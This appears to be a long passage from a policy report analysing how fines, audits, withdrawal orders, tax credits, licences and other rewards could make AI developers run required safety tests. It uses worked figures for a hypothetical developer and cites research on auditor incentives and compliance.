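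Based on the published averages, auditors under the old arrangement reported about 16% of readings as over the limit when the true share was about 44%, so the regulator could see roughly a third of violations. Under the new arrangement, they reported about 33% when the true share was about 38%, so it could see roughly 86%. If AI audits improved that much, and every violation in an audit report led to a $1.2 billion fine, the invented developer's expected penalty would rise from about $420 million to just over $1 billion. The developer would then have a reason to run the tests even if the fine stayed the same.

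AI audits may not improve that much. An engineer can remeasure the same pollutant at the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment, but AI auditors have no equally standard way to measure whether a model is dangerous. It should be much easier for them to check whether the developer ran three months of tests, which is all this rule requires. Random assignment would also be harder to arrange with only a few frontier developers and a small pool of qualified auditors.

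The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, but they did not randomise it separately. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, an auditor with a guaranteed fee could still take a bribe if nobody checked their readings, and an auditor who faced checks would still want a reputation for leniency if factories could choose whom to hire.

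The new arrangement didn't end false reporting, and each year about 30% of the factories assigned to it submitted no audit. The regulator was also already using its powers, and had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the factories in the year before the experiment began. Honest audits might have had less effect if the factories had expected the regulator to ignore the results.

For AI, Gujarat's experience is most relevant to the Illinois law, which requires developers to hire their own auditors. If developers also set the fee and can replace auditors they dislike, the auditors will have the same conflict of interest as under Gujarat's old system. A state could instead collect a fee from every developer, assign the auditors itself and pay a second team to repeat some of the work.

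The same conflict could affect embedded evaluators. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Evaluators who spend every day with a developer's staff seem particularly exposed, even if someone else pays them. Rotating them between companies might help.

### What to pay the auditor for

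A government that pays auditors itself still has to decide what to reward. Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, use a simulation to argue that paying auditors a bounty for each violation they find would fail, although it looks efficient because the government pays only for results.

The simulation has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, which tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. Auditors can invest in good tools and detect 60% of unsafe companies, or save the money and detect none. Before any government payment, a good auditor loses 1 unit and a poor one breaks even. The government can't tell good auditors from poor ones, but the companies can, and one strategy open to a company is to develop its AI safely only if its auditor is good.

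A bounty of 1.2 units fails because it leaves good auditors worse off than poor ones. Companies behave safely when they face a good auditor, so the auditor has nothing to report, earns no bounty and loses 1 unit. Poor auditors break even, so the others copy them, and the companies become unsafe again.

Bova et al. propose *vigilant incentives* instead. The government pays every auditor 1.2 units but takes the money back from any auditor that missed unsafe behaviour. A good auditor whose companies behave safely keeps the payment and ends up with 0.2 units, while a poor auditor whose companies behave unsafely loses it and ends up with nothing. In the simulation, many but not all auditors now invest in good tools, and companies behave unsafely less often.

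This depends on the government finding out what the auditors missed, but a government that could always do that would hardly need auditors. Gujarat's repeat measurements suggest a cheaper version in which the government checks only a random sample. The accuracy bonus there also avoided the problem with bounties, because an auditor could earn it even at a clean factory.

The simulation compares auditors with a government that inspects companies directly and is equally good at detection. Direct inspection is better at stopping unsafe behaviour when the danger is serious, but it also slows companies down when the danger is small. Auditors under vigilant incentives mostly stop investing when the danger is small, which avoids some unnecessary regulation.

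The payoffs are invented, so the simulation can show how a bounty might fail but not how likely it is to fail in practice. Paying auditors also helped less with 10 AI companies than with 50, which is discouraging for frontier AI because it has few developers.

### Harms larger than the company

So far the penalty has been for skipping the tests, whether or not the model does harm. A government could also wait and make the developer pay for whatever damage its model causes. The government then wouldn't need to decide which tests are necessary, because the developer would have its own reason to run any test that prevented enough damage.

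The approach fails when the damage could exceed everything the developer owns. Suppose the invented developer could pay at most $100 billion, and skipping the tests adds half a percentage point to the chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected damage is $5 billion, five times what the developer would gain. But the developer's own expected loss is half a percent of $100 billion, or $500 million, so skipping the tests still looks profitable. Economists call this the *judgment-proof problem*, a name that comes from Steven Shavell's work.

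The developer's wealth also limits how large Becker's fines can be. A regulator that catches one violation in a hundred would need a fine of $100 billion, which would take everything the developer has. At any lower detection rate, the developer could not pay a fine large enough to deter it.

A regulator can at least secure some of the money in advance. Gujarat's regulator had made about 3% of the factories post a bank guarantee against their future environmental performance. A similar guarantee of $1.2 billion would ensure that the hypothetical developer could pay the maximum European fine, but it would cover only about 0.1% of the damage from a trillion-dollar disaster.

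Charging for damage can fail even if the developer is rich enough to pay. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a developer that expects less harm from its product than the regulator does. The developer can release an AI system to everyone at once or test it on a limited group first, which may reveal how harmful the system is before the developer decides on a full release.

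If the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, charging the developer for actual damage leads to the right decision. The developer expects to pay for all the harm it causes to others, so it takes that harm into account. But a developer that is more optimistic than the regulator expects a smaller bill and releases systems that the regulator would hold back. A developer that sees no risk would always release, however large the bill could be.

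The regulator might think that the invented developer adds a 1% chance of $80 billion in damage by skipping the tests, which makes the expected damage $800 million. The developer might put the chance at 0.1%, and so expect to pay only $80 million. It could pay either amount, but it bases its decision on the lower one.

The regulator could instead charge in advance, using its own estimate of the damage. In the model, the right charge also has to correct for the developer's optimism, but only the developer knows how optimistic it is. A more pessimistic developer would pay less, so every developer has a reason to exaggerate its worries.

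Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should control the release directly. When uncertainty is high, it should require a trial with a limited number of users. After seeing the results, it should approve the full release or order the developer to withdraw the system. In the model, this works even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes, and even if the developer can't pay for all the damage.

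The conclusion supports a testing rule like the one the invented developer faces, but a regulator would still need a penalty. In the model, the developer obeys the limits on release. A real regulator has to give the developer a reason to obey, so it must still decide how large the fine should be. Guerreiro and colleagues also note that a tax could achieve the same result as direct control if it confiscated the developer's revenue whenever the developer departed from the right decision. Such a tax would be very similar to a heavy fine for breaking a rule.

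A fine for skipping safety tests has an advantage over charging for damage, because the developer owes it even if nothing goes wrong. Optimism about the model's safety therefore doesn't weaken the deterrent, although optimism about escaping detection still does.

The model offers less reassurance about irreversible disasters, because it assumes that withdrawing a system stops all further harm and that the trial itself can't cause a permanent catastrophe. If an AI system could do irreversible damage during a limited trial, the regulator would need tests that didn't involve the public.

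### Choosing the maximum fine

To deter a developer, a fine must be at least the gain from non-compliance divided by how much non-compliance raises the developer's chance of paying the fine. But a law has to set the maximum fine years before anyone knows these figures for a particular launch.

Turnover is a convenient substitute because companies already report it. It works less well for an AI developer inside a larger business. Google's turnover in 2023 was more than $300 billion, so a 3% penalty would be over $9 billion, although most of that turnover had little to do with its AI models. Profit would be a worse substitute because many AI developers are unprofitable.

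A proposal for the United Kingdom would cap the fine at the estimated cost of training the largest model the company has ever trained, even if the company never released it. The regulator would estimate that cost by multiplying the amount of computing by its lowest commercial price over the past 12 months. The actual fine would depend on how far the company had departed from the rules, and could be much higher if the company had ignored a voluntary code and something had gone wrong.

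This cap would grow as developers invested more in training, and regulators would not have to separate an AI division's turnover from its parent's. But training cost does not measure the gain from skipping a test. If the invented developer's largest model had cost $2 billion to train, the maximum fine would deter it at a 50% chance of paying, assuming no mistaken penalties. If the model had cost $500 million, the maximum would be too low even if the developer were certain to pay, because the early launch would still be worth $1 billion.

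The cap would also give developers a new reason to hide computing power, since reporting less would lower their maximum penalty. The regulator would need a way to verify the figures. Specialised models, such as those for biology, are another difficulty because they can be dangerous yet cheap to train. Under the proposal, their maximum might depend on turnover instead.

A law could avoid some of these problems by setting the maximum penalty at the highest of a share of turnover, the training cost and a multiple of the gain from the violation. The multiple matters most for deterrence, because a regulator that could recover five times the gain would need only a 20% chance of success to deter the violation, however much the developer's sales had grown since the law passed. The regulator would still have to prove the size of the gain, which is hard for an outsider to estimate.

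### Fines, withdrawal and personal liability

Becker argued that fines have an important advantage over most other punishments because the public receives the money the offender loses, so society as a whole loses almost nothing beyond the expense of collection. Prison hurts the offender and also costs the public money for guards and buildings. Taking an AI model off the market resembles prison because customers lose a product they were using and nobody receives what the developer loses.

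| Penalty | Who bears the cost | When the cost arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Mainly the company's owners | After the investigation and any appeal |
| Withdrawal of a model | The owners, and customers who rely on the model | When the order takes effect |
| Suspension of development | The owners at first, and later customers waiting for the next model | The work stops at once, but the lost sales come later |
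| Personal liability | The executives responsible | After a case against each person, though the fear of one may affect decisions earlier |

A fine deters less the later it is paid. A developer that values money a year from now at 10% less than money today would treat a $1.2 billion fine in three years as a cost of about $875 million. That is less than the $1 billion gain from the violation, so the fine would not deter the developer even if it were certain to pay. Charging interest from the date of the violation would solve this, as would requiring the developer to deposit the money while it appeals.

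A *withdrawal order* takes effect sooner, but it may have to last a long time. Assume that a month off the market costs the invented developer as much as a month of delay, about $317 million. If the chance of an order is 20%, the order would have to last about 16 months to deter the developer. An order covering only Europe, which supplies a quarter of the profit, would have to last more than five years, and few models stay competitive for that long.

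The estimate may be too pessimistic, because businesses that suddenly lose a model may switch to a rival for good. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system until it is shown to comply may hurt more than a fine. He also expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year of enforcement. This is one vendor's forecast, but it is consistent with the calculation for companies whose customers can't tolerate interruptions.

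Those customers did nothing wrong, and some of them may be hospitals or government agencies. The regulator could give them time to change suppliers, but the developer would keep earning money until they did. The harm to customers also makes it harder for a government to carry out the threat, especially if it is a customer itself.

*Suspension* before a launch can prevent the harm. If an embedded evaluator reports that the tests haven't begun, the regulator can block the release until they are complete. But blocking the release doesn't by itself deter developers from trying to launch early. A developer that tries and fails ends up roughly where it would have been if it had complied, so it has little to lose. The regulator should therefore add a fine for the attempt.

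The less often a regulator catches violators, the more severe a suspension should be. Bova et al. consider three versions: slowing an unsafe company to the speed of a safe one, slowing it to half that speed, and barring it completely. They doubt that governments could bar a company with a strong market position, and point to Microsoft, which faced legal action over anti-competitive behaviour and still operates in the same markets. They prefer half speed as a compromise but would keep a complete ban available for truly reckless conduct.

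*Personal liability* penalizes the people who make the decisions. British financial regulation holds senior managers responsible for failures in their areas, with penalties that include fines, bans from the industry and, in extreme cases, prison. A similar rule for AI would make an executive more reluctant to approve an early launch, even if the company could afford the fine.

A much smaller penalty may be enough to deter an executive, who receives only part of what the company gains. If an early launch would bring an executive a $5 million bonus, a 20% chance of personally losing $25 million would cancel it out. Founders are harder to deter. One who owned a tenth of the invented developer would gain about $100 million from skipping the tests, and would need to face a 20% chance of losing $500 million. A ban from the industry or a prison sentence might be the only penalty that large.

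Personal liability also helps with the judgment-proof problem. A company can't lose more than it owns, but its executives can still lose their careers and their freedom. Personal liability wouldn't enable anyone to pay for a trillion-dollar disaster, but it could give executives a stronger reason to prevent one.

Many people contribute to the launch of an AI model, so proving who was responsible can be difficult. A rule that punished honest mistakes might also lead cautious executives to refuse the job, leaving the decisions to people who worry less about risk. Limiting executives' liability to wilful neglect and gross misconduct would reduce this danger. The law should also stop the company from reimbursing them, or the penalty would become another fine on the company.

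### Signs that the penalty isn't working

A penalty has most clearly failed when a developer treats fines as a running cost. The hypothetical developer could set aside its expected penalty of $240 million for every early launch and still gain from it. The reserve alone wouldn't prove that the developer treats fines this way, because a company may have to set money aside for a case under way. Repeated violations after the company has paid a fine would be much stronger evidence.

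Audit prices can give an earlier warning. In Gujarat, the usual price of an audit was too low to cover the measurements, which suggested that factories were buying a favourable report instead of an inspection. If most developers report scores just inside a safety limit, the regulator should also repeat some of the tests to check whether the models are really that similar.

If developers that have followed the rules start leaving the jurisdiction by blocking its users, the cost of compliance or the risk of a mistaken penalty may be too high. Raising the fine would make this worse. The regulator would do better to look for errors in its investigations or give developers more reason to stay.

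A year with no recorded violations could mean that every developer ran its tests, or that auditors missed the ones that didn't. If a regulator judged auditors by how many violations they found, it would risk punishing those whose work had deterred violations. Repeating a random sample of audits is a better check, because it can reveal violations that the first audits missed.

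## Setting a reward that changes behaviour

To get the hypothetical developer to run the tests, a reward has to make up for the full $1 billion it would lose, which is $50 million for testing and $950 million from the delay. A grant that covered only the testing bill would not be enough. The reward usually has to be larger still, because some developers that skip the tests will collect it too.

### Making the developer prove it

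Suppose the government pays a reward to any developer that declares it has run the tests, but withholds it when a spot check finds the declaration is false, which happens for one false declaration in five. A developer that skips the tests and launches early keeps its $1 billion gain and still has an 80% chance of collecting the reward. Running the tests raises that chance to 100%, which adds only a fifth of the reward to what the developer can expect to receive. The reward therefore has to be $5 billion to match the gain from launching early.

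Cheating is much harder if the government pays only after seeing test logs, a cloud company's bills and an outside auditor's report. If 90% of false claims fail, a developer that skips the tests and lies still has a 10% chance of being paid. Testing therefore raises its expected payment by nine-tenths of the reward, and a reward of about $1.11 billion is enough to make testing worthwhile.

A smaller reward can be worse than none. Suppose the government offered $2 billion and relied on the developer's word that it had complied. Complying would earn the developer $2 billion, while launching early would earn it $1 billion plus an 80% chance of the reward, or $2.6 billion on average. The developer would skip the tests, and the government would spend an average of $1.6 billion without changing the developer's behaviour.

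Honest claims can fail too, and if 5% of them do, the reward has to grow.

| How the government decides | False claims that fail | Honest claims that fail | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the developer's word, with spot checks | 20% | 0% | $5 billion |
| Takes the developer's word, with spot checks | 20% | 5% | $6.7 billion |
| Requires proof first | 90% | 0% | $1.11 billion |
| Requires proof first | 90% | 5% | $1.18 billion |

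The 90% figure is higher than the 20% chance of a fine used earlier because refusing a reward is easier than imposing a fine. To fine the developer, the regulator has to find evidence that the tests didn't happen, so missing records help the developer. But it can refuse a reward simply because it isn't convinced that they did happen, and a developer with missing records then loses the money. A reward can therefore put the burden of proof on the developer, which knows whether it ran the tests and holds most of the evidence.

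A law can do something similar by fining developers that can't produce records. But then a compliant developer with a gap in its records pays a fine, whereas under a reward scheme it only misses out on the reward.

Charging a fee for each claim would make the reward cheaper. If a claim costs $111 million and false claims succeed one time in ten, a developer that skipped the tests would on average only recover the fee. An honest developer would have $1 billion left after the fee, the same amount it gave up by testing. In principle, a fee could also fix the scheme that relies on the developer's word, but it would have to be $4 billion, and an honest developer whose claim was wrongly rejected would lose all of it.

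### What governments can offer

The simplest reward is money, often provided through the tax system. *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a 25% tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more on AI security research than it did the year before, publish its findings with dangerous details removed, and maintain a publicly available risk management policy. The credit would expire after ten years.

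Even if the invented developer's tests qualified, the credit would be worth $12.5 million, or just over 1% of what it gains by skipping them. A credit for research spending can't do much to offset the cost of delay, because lost sales don't count as research spending. The credit is also worth little to a developer that owes no tax, unless the government pays out the unused credit in cash or lets the developer use it in a later year. The qualifying research covers eight areas, including data privacy and collaboration between people and AI, so a developer could earn the credit without making a catastrophe any less likely.

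The credit could go to customers instead. Arbel (2026), a law professor at the University of Alabama, suggests in *Catalytic Regulation* that businesses could get back perhaps 10% of what they spend on AI services that have a safety certificate. The invented developer has a turnover of $40 billion, so its customers would get back up to $4 billion a year, and it could lose many of them if it lost the certificate. The credit would also affect foreign developers that sell to Americans. Arbel points out that Korean and Japanese manufacturers redesigned their products to qualify for American energy-efficiency credits. However, most of the $4 billion would subsidise purchases that customers were going to make anyway.

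*Public contracts* could also serve as a reward. Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter" that would give developers with strong safety records priority in federal procurement, faster security clearances, simpler compliance procedures and access to government data for safety research. A contract is worth only the profit the developer makes on it. If half of each sale is profit, the hypothetical developer would need about $2.2 billion in government sales that it would not have won without the priority to earn a reward of $1.11 billion.

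*Faster approval* reduces delay, the most expensive part of compliance. Each month of delay costs the invented developer about $317 million, so a regulator could offer a reward of that size, at almost no cost to the budget, by cutting a month from its review of the test results. But a government can speed up an approval only if the developer needs one, and general-purpose models mostly don't need approval for ordinary use. If a country started to license them, it should review safe developers' models sooner but just as carefully. It would also have to avoid slowing other developers' reviews to make the reward more valuable.

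Subsidised or priority computing power is a further option, and for a developer short of chips it might be worth more than cash.

### Lighter supervision under the EU code of practice

The EU already offers a modest reward of this kind. Developers that sign its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by following the code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), this gives them less administrative work and more legal certainty than proving compliance in another way. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* adds that the AI Office will help all providers to comply, "especially Code of Practice signatories".

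The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is not on the list. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

We can't tell from the long list of signatories how much the reward mattered. The duties apply to a developer whether or not it signs, so signing may have been the cheapest way to meet them. Suppose signing saved the hypothetical developer $10 million in legal and staff costs. That might well be enough to make it sign a code it already mostly followed, but it is only 1% of the $1 billion the developer would gain by skipping three months of tests.

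Lighter supervision can also undermine the penalties if it means fewer inspections. A proposal for the United Kingdom would reward companies that have a clean record with fewer audits. If that cut a violator's chance of paying a $1.2 billion fine from 50% to 20%, the expected penalty would fall from $600 million to $240 million. A developer could also build up a clean record in order to cheat later. Reducing paperwork without reducing inspections would be safer.

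### Legal protection and California's SB 813

A government can also protect developers from lawsuits. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers an *affirmative defence* against some civil claims, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Such a defence can defeat a claim even if the developer's system caused the harm. Private organisations designated by the state's Attorney General would have issued the certificates.

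The law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 offers much less. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" when someone sues over harm from an AI system. A court can take the audit into account, but the developer can still lose. Audits are voluntary. The law mainly creates a system for designating expert auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations, and gives a state agency until January 2028 to write the criteria. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that an executive order later in September brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

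The developer may still pay its own auditor. The law forbids payments that depend on the result and requires the agency to consider conflicts of interest, but an auditor could still be lenient to keep a client, as auditors were under Gujarat's old system. A court that knew of this conflict might give the audit little weight, which would reduce the reward further.

Even full immunity might not be worth much to the developers that most need persuading. If the invented developer expected to pay $80 million in damages on average for its tested model, immunity would be worth only that much to it. A developer more worried about damages would value immunity more, but it would also have more reason to run the tests without a reward.

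Full protection also has a drawback for the public, because a certified developer would no longer have to worry about paying for damage that the certified tests had missed. The signed version avoids most of this problem but provides a weaker incentive.

### The case for catalytic regulation

Arbel uses the term *catalytic regulation* for a policy built on rewards such as tax credits, public contracts and prizes. He argues that it suits the United States because federal politicians see AI as a race with China and don't want to restrict American companies.

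He also argues that nobody yet knows enough to write good mandates. Scores on many safety tests rise as models become generally more capable, so a better score may not mean that the model is safer. Rewards could pay for research into better tests, which a later law could require. In the meantime, the best developers' practices could help courts decide what counts as reasonable care.

Arbel does not think a lack of money is what holds back safety research. OpenAI promised one safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but he says the team got only 1% to 2%. He compares this with drugs for rare diseases, which rich pharmaceutical companies neglected until the Orphan Drug Act of 1983 offered them a tax credit. Regulators approved hundreds of such drugs in the following decades. A tax credit for safety research might similarly influence where a research director assigns the next team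 of engineers.

The comparison works well for research budgets, where a small subsidy can change a close decision. It is much less convincing for a launch, because the invented developer stands to lose $950 million to a rival, far more than a modest credit would offset.

The most serious objection, which Arbel acknowledges, is that developers could claim safety credits for ordinary research. He replies that they already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational to risk their reputations on elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy. But a developer could collect $100 million from a 25% credit without diverting anything, by describing $400 million of work it was already doing as safety research. Arbel says his longer proposal includes audits and formal attestations to deal with this, and preventing false claims would depend mostly on them.

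Arbel also hopes to use prestige, through a presidential medal for AI safety and a public ranking. He cites a workplace-safety programme whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. Some of that gap may exist because safer workplaces are more likely to join. His claim that developers can't reliably fake their way up a ranking seems too confident, since a developer can train its models for the tests the ranking uses.

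The political argument has weakened since Arbel made it in April 2026. Illinois passed a law with fines in July, and members of Congress have since introduced bills with much larger fines. The full proposal, *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel), also goes beyond rewards. It would take tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety projects. An earlier version, *TAX LEVERS FOR A SAFER AI FUTURE* (Arbel, 2025), included penalties for non-compliance.

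### How rewards go wrong

Suppose five developers face the testing rule and three would run the tests even without a reward. The government can't tell which three, so it offers all five $1.11 billion each. It spends about $5.6 billion to change the behaviour of two developers, at a cost of about $2.8 billion each. The other three receive a total of $3.3 billion for doing what they had already planned.

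The government might try to pay only for improvement. ARI's proposal does this by requiring a developer to spend more than it did the previous year. This also stops a developer from taking $200 million in public money for safety research and moving $200 million of its own safety budget into training a more capable model.

A rule that pays for improvement rewards a poor starting point. A developer that spends $200 million on safety every year would get nothing, while one that raised its spending from $10 million to $20 million would qualify. The rule also encourages developers to move spending between years. Suppose a developer spent $100 million last year and plans to spend $200 million over the next two. It would never qualify if it split the money evenly, but it would qualify in the second year if it spent $50 million and then $150 million, even though the total is the same.

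Averaging the baseline over several years would make this harder. There would still be a choice between paying for improvement, which leaves out developers that were careful from the start, and paying everyone who meets a fixed standard, which gives those developers a windfall. The fixed standard seems better where the danger is serious, because at least no developer gains from having been careless.

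A large reward can also attract new entrants. A smaller company might expect to lose $500 million by building a frontier model. Testing and delay would cost it only another $150 million, because it has few customers. With a reward of $1.11 billion, it would expect to make $460 million, so it would join the race as a sixth developer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting the same resources among more companies shifts them towards speed. A reward might do more harm than such a split, because it would also bring new money into the industry.

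The government could avoid attracting the smaller company by tying the reward to the profit each developer loses by waiting. It would then have to estimate that lost profit, which is the hardest estimate for outsiders to make. It could use past sales as a substitute, but that would favour established developers.

Finally, a reward may *speed up the developer that receives it*. The three developers that had planned to test anyway would each have another $1.11 billion to spend on their next models. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) modelled technology races in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* and found that, in several scenarios, rewarding developers that follow safety measures may make development faster while keeping their choices safe. They present this as an advantage, which it probably is for a technology with well-understood risks.

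Faster development is less clearly an advantage if safety research can't keep up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes from AI that is ahead of safety research, so faster development could increase the risk even if every developer ran the required tests. Audits and fines tend to slow AI down instead. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that they raise safety spending but reduce the profits from AI, which might slow its adoption, though the model assumes perfect enforcement.

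### Paying for results

A government grant paid in advance to the developer with the best reputation for safety gives that developer no new reason to run safety tests, because the money doesn't depend on them. The grant may even make things worse if a rival responds to its better-funded competitor by cutting its own tests.

Choosing which developer to reward is also harder than it seems. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers that trade safety against performance as they race to build a new AI system. Under some assumptions, when developers disagree enough about how costly safety is, a subsidy does more for overall safety if it goes to the one that thinks safety is expensive, even though an official judging by reputation alone would probably choose the other.

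Beliefs about the danger also matter, and they can favour the opposite choice. According to *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, if one developer sees almost no risk of disaster, it is typically better to subsidise its more cautious competitor. If their beliefs are closer together, the right choice is unclear. These results are compatible because one is about the cost of safety and the other about the risk of disaster. But to apply them, an official would need to know what each developer privately believed about both.

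Paying a developer for the safety level it actually reaches avoids much of this. The government sets a standard and offers every developer the same terms for meeting it. A careful developer can't relax after receiving the money, and a less careful one can still earn the reward, so it has less reason to respond recklessly.

*Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, which summarises joint work with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, finds that a subsidy developers can spend only on safety research does more for safety than one they can spend as they like. A subsidy for developers that certify a minimum level of safety, or a penalty for those that fall short, can do significantly better still, and at a lower cost. These results come from a theoretical model, so they support the ranking but don't show how large the advantage is.

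The certificate in that model is based on an audit of the developer's spending plans. A real developer could present an excellent plan and then abandon it when a rival announced a launch. OpenAI's safety team, for example, received far less computing power than it was promised. The government should therefore pay the invented developer after the tests, or pay in stages and hold back enough money that finishing the tests is always worthwhile.

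### Licences that only compliant developers want

In the schemes described so far, the government checks each claim and then decides whether to pay. It might instead offer terms that only a compliant developer would accept. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) shows when this is possible.

In one model, an AI provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence from a menu. Each licence sets the highest price the provider may charge, which depends on how its system performs when the regulator tests it. The regulator wants every compliant provider to expect at least one licence to earn back more than the fee. It also wants non-compliant providers to expect to break even at best on every licence, so that they choose to stay out of the market.

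The main theorem says that such a menu exists if, and only if, every random mixture of non-compliant behaviour also counts as non-compliant. (There is also a technical condition, which roughly means that exact borderline cases must count as non-compliant.)

Mixtures matter because a provider could use one to pass a test without improving any model. Suppose a regulator requires a model to refuse more than 85% of dangerous requests about biology and more than 85% of those about hacking. Model A refuses 100% of the biology requests but only 80% of the hacking requests, and Model B does the reverse, so both fail. If the provider sent each request to A or B with equal probability, the combined service would refuse 90% of both kinds and pass.

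On any licence, the combined service's expected earnings are the average of what models A and B would earn, so if neither model can earn back the fee, the combination can't either. Whatever menu of licences the regulator offers, it must either exclude a service that meets its rule or offer a licence that is profitable for at least one model that fails it.

This is a problem for checklists, which are common in regulation. A provider that fails any item is non-compliant, but a mixture of systems that fail different items may pass them all. Singh and colleagues show that a regulator can protect itself by treating every such mixture as non-compliant, though it will then reject some providers that meet the original rule. It can also replace the checklist with a weighted average of the scores, because a mixture can never have a higher average than the best system in it.

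The weakness of an average for dangerous capabilities is that a model could make up for helping with biological weapons by being very good at refusing to help hackers. A regulator might therefore reasonably keep the checklist and accept that its licences will sort providers imperfectly.

The researchers also tried the licences on image classifiers trained to tell land birds from water birds. In the training pictures, 95% of the water birds appeared against water, so a model could do well by using the background. A licence cost 15 units and could pay up to 250. A model trained to do well even on unusual pictures, such as a water bird on land, eventually earned the maximum. An ordinary model that often relied on the background never earned back its fee. The regulator had to define the forbidden behaviour in advance, which was fairly easy for birds but would be much harder for a frontier model.

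Like a reward that requires proof, these licences treat the provider as non-compliant by default and reward it for evidence that it complies. But they rely on tests of how a system behaves, while the invented developer's rule requires three months of testing. A model could behave well without that testing, so the regulator would still need records. The theorem also assumes that one provider's results don't depend on what the others do. Much of the invented developer's gain comes from beating a rival to market, so the theorem can't be used to work out how large its reward should be.

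### Starting and stopping a reward

A reward that has worked for several years may look unnecessary, especially if most of the money goes to developers that now seem committed to testing. There is little evidence on what happens when a government withdraws such a reward, but a model of another industry gives a reason for caution.

In *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?*, Polyak and Zdyrski (2026) modelled pharmaceutical companies that either comply with safety rules or cut corners. In the model, whichever strategy pays better spreads through the industry. Regulators and the public decide how closely to watch, and they lose interest when almost everyone complies. Companies that comply receive a subsidy from active regulators, and those that don't may face fines and public penalties. The researchers fitted the model to data on the American industry from 2010 to 2024.

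They then compared an industry in which 95% of companies complied at the start with one in which only 5% did. The first industry needed a subsidy of 0.325 in the model's units to end with more than 90% of companies complying, and the second needed 0.35, about 8% more. With a subsidy below 0.30, compliance collapsed in both. Restoring compliance was more expensive than maintaining it because compliance spreads slowly when almost no companies comply.

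The difference is small and depends on when the researchers measured the result. They measured it after 150 time units, each representing about a year, so no government could use the 8% figure to plan a budget. The starting point affects how long recovery takes, but the model doesn't have separate good and bad states in which an industry gets permanently stuck. The model also fits the compliance data only moderately well.

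Cutting the subsidy by 20% made compliance collapse, while raising it by 20% increased long-run average compliance by no more than five percentage points. This is partly because the researchers ran the experiment with the industry already very close to the point of collapse. Still, a government that doesn't know how close its own industry is to that point has good reason to reduce a reward gradually. ARI's proposal would end the whole credit after ten years. The time limit is meant to prompt a review, and a review a few years earlier would leave time to see whether developers kept up their safety work as the credit shrank.

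Raising red tape by 20% in the model made compliance collapse, as cutting the subsidy had, because the paperwork raised the cost of complying beyond what the subsidy and penalties could offset. The steep rise in cost is an assumption of the model, but a reward that requires proof also creates paperwork. If the invented developer had to spend $30 million to prove that it had run the tests, and a cheat could fake the proof at no cost, the reward would have to rise by about $33 million. The increase is a small price for avoiding a $5 billion reward, provided that the regulator asks only for records that help it to tell developers that ran the tests from those that cheated.

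## Choosing between penalties and rewards, and combining them

A $1 billion reward that only compliant developers could collect would offset the hypothetical developer's gain from skipping its tests as well as an expected penalty of $1 billion would. But the reward and the penalty would cost the government different amounts, and they would have different effects on developers that can't comply or would rather leave, and on a race between rivals.

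### A threat can be used again

A government has to pay a reward each time a developer complies. Threatening a fine costs much less, because a developer that complies isn't fined and the government can make the same threat to the next one. In *Carrots, Sticks and the Multiplication Effect*, Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2005) describe a dictator who controls the whole world with a single bullet, because each person would rather obey than be shot.

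Suppose five developers would each gain $1 billion by skipping the tests. The regulator can see who skips them, but it has only enough lawyers to win one fine of $1.2 billion. It publishes a list of the five and announces that it will sue the first violator on the list. Developer A, at the top, would be $200 million worse off if it skipped the tests, so it runs them. Developer B can predict this and knows that it would be the first violator if it skipped them, so it runs them too. The same reasoning applies down to Developer E. The regulator gets five sets of tests without going to court, while rewarding all five would cost at least $5 billion.

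Without the list, all five developers might skip the tests. If they did and the regulator sued one at random, each would face a 20% chance of the fine, or an expected penalty of $240 million. No developer would give up $1 billion to avoid that. But if four developers were testing, the fifth would certainly be fined for skipping, so it would test too. Either outcome could last, depending on what each developer expected the others to do.

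Splitting the fine among all five developers whenever any of them broke the rule would be even worse. A developer that ran its tests would save at most its own share of $240 million, so all five would skip the tests.

Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest explain riots in a similar way. A few police officers can keep a crowd calm because they could easily arrest the first person to throw a stone, but once a riot has started, each rioter is unlikely to be arrested. Similarly, one developer's early launch might set off others if the regulator had no lawyers left for a second case.

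The multiplication effect disappears if the developers can coordinate. The other four could pay Developer A a little over $200 million to skip its tests and take the fine, then launch early themselves. The fine would have to be $5 billion to make this unprofitable for the group. The payment would be hard to hide, but there are so few frontier developers that a regulator shouldn't rely on one team of lawyers to control them all.

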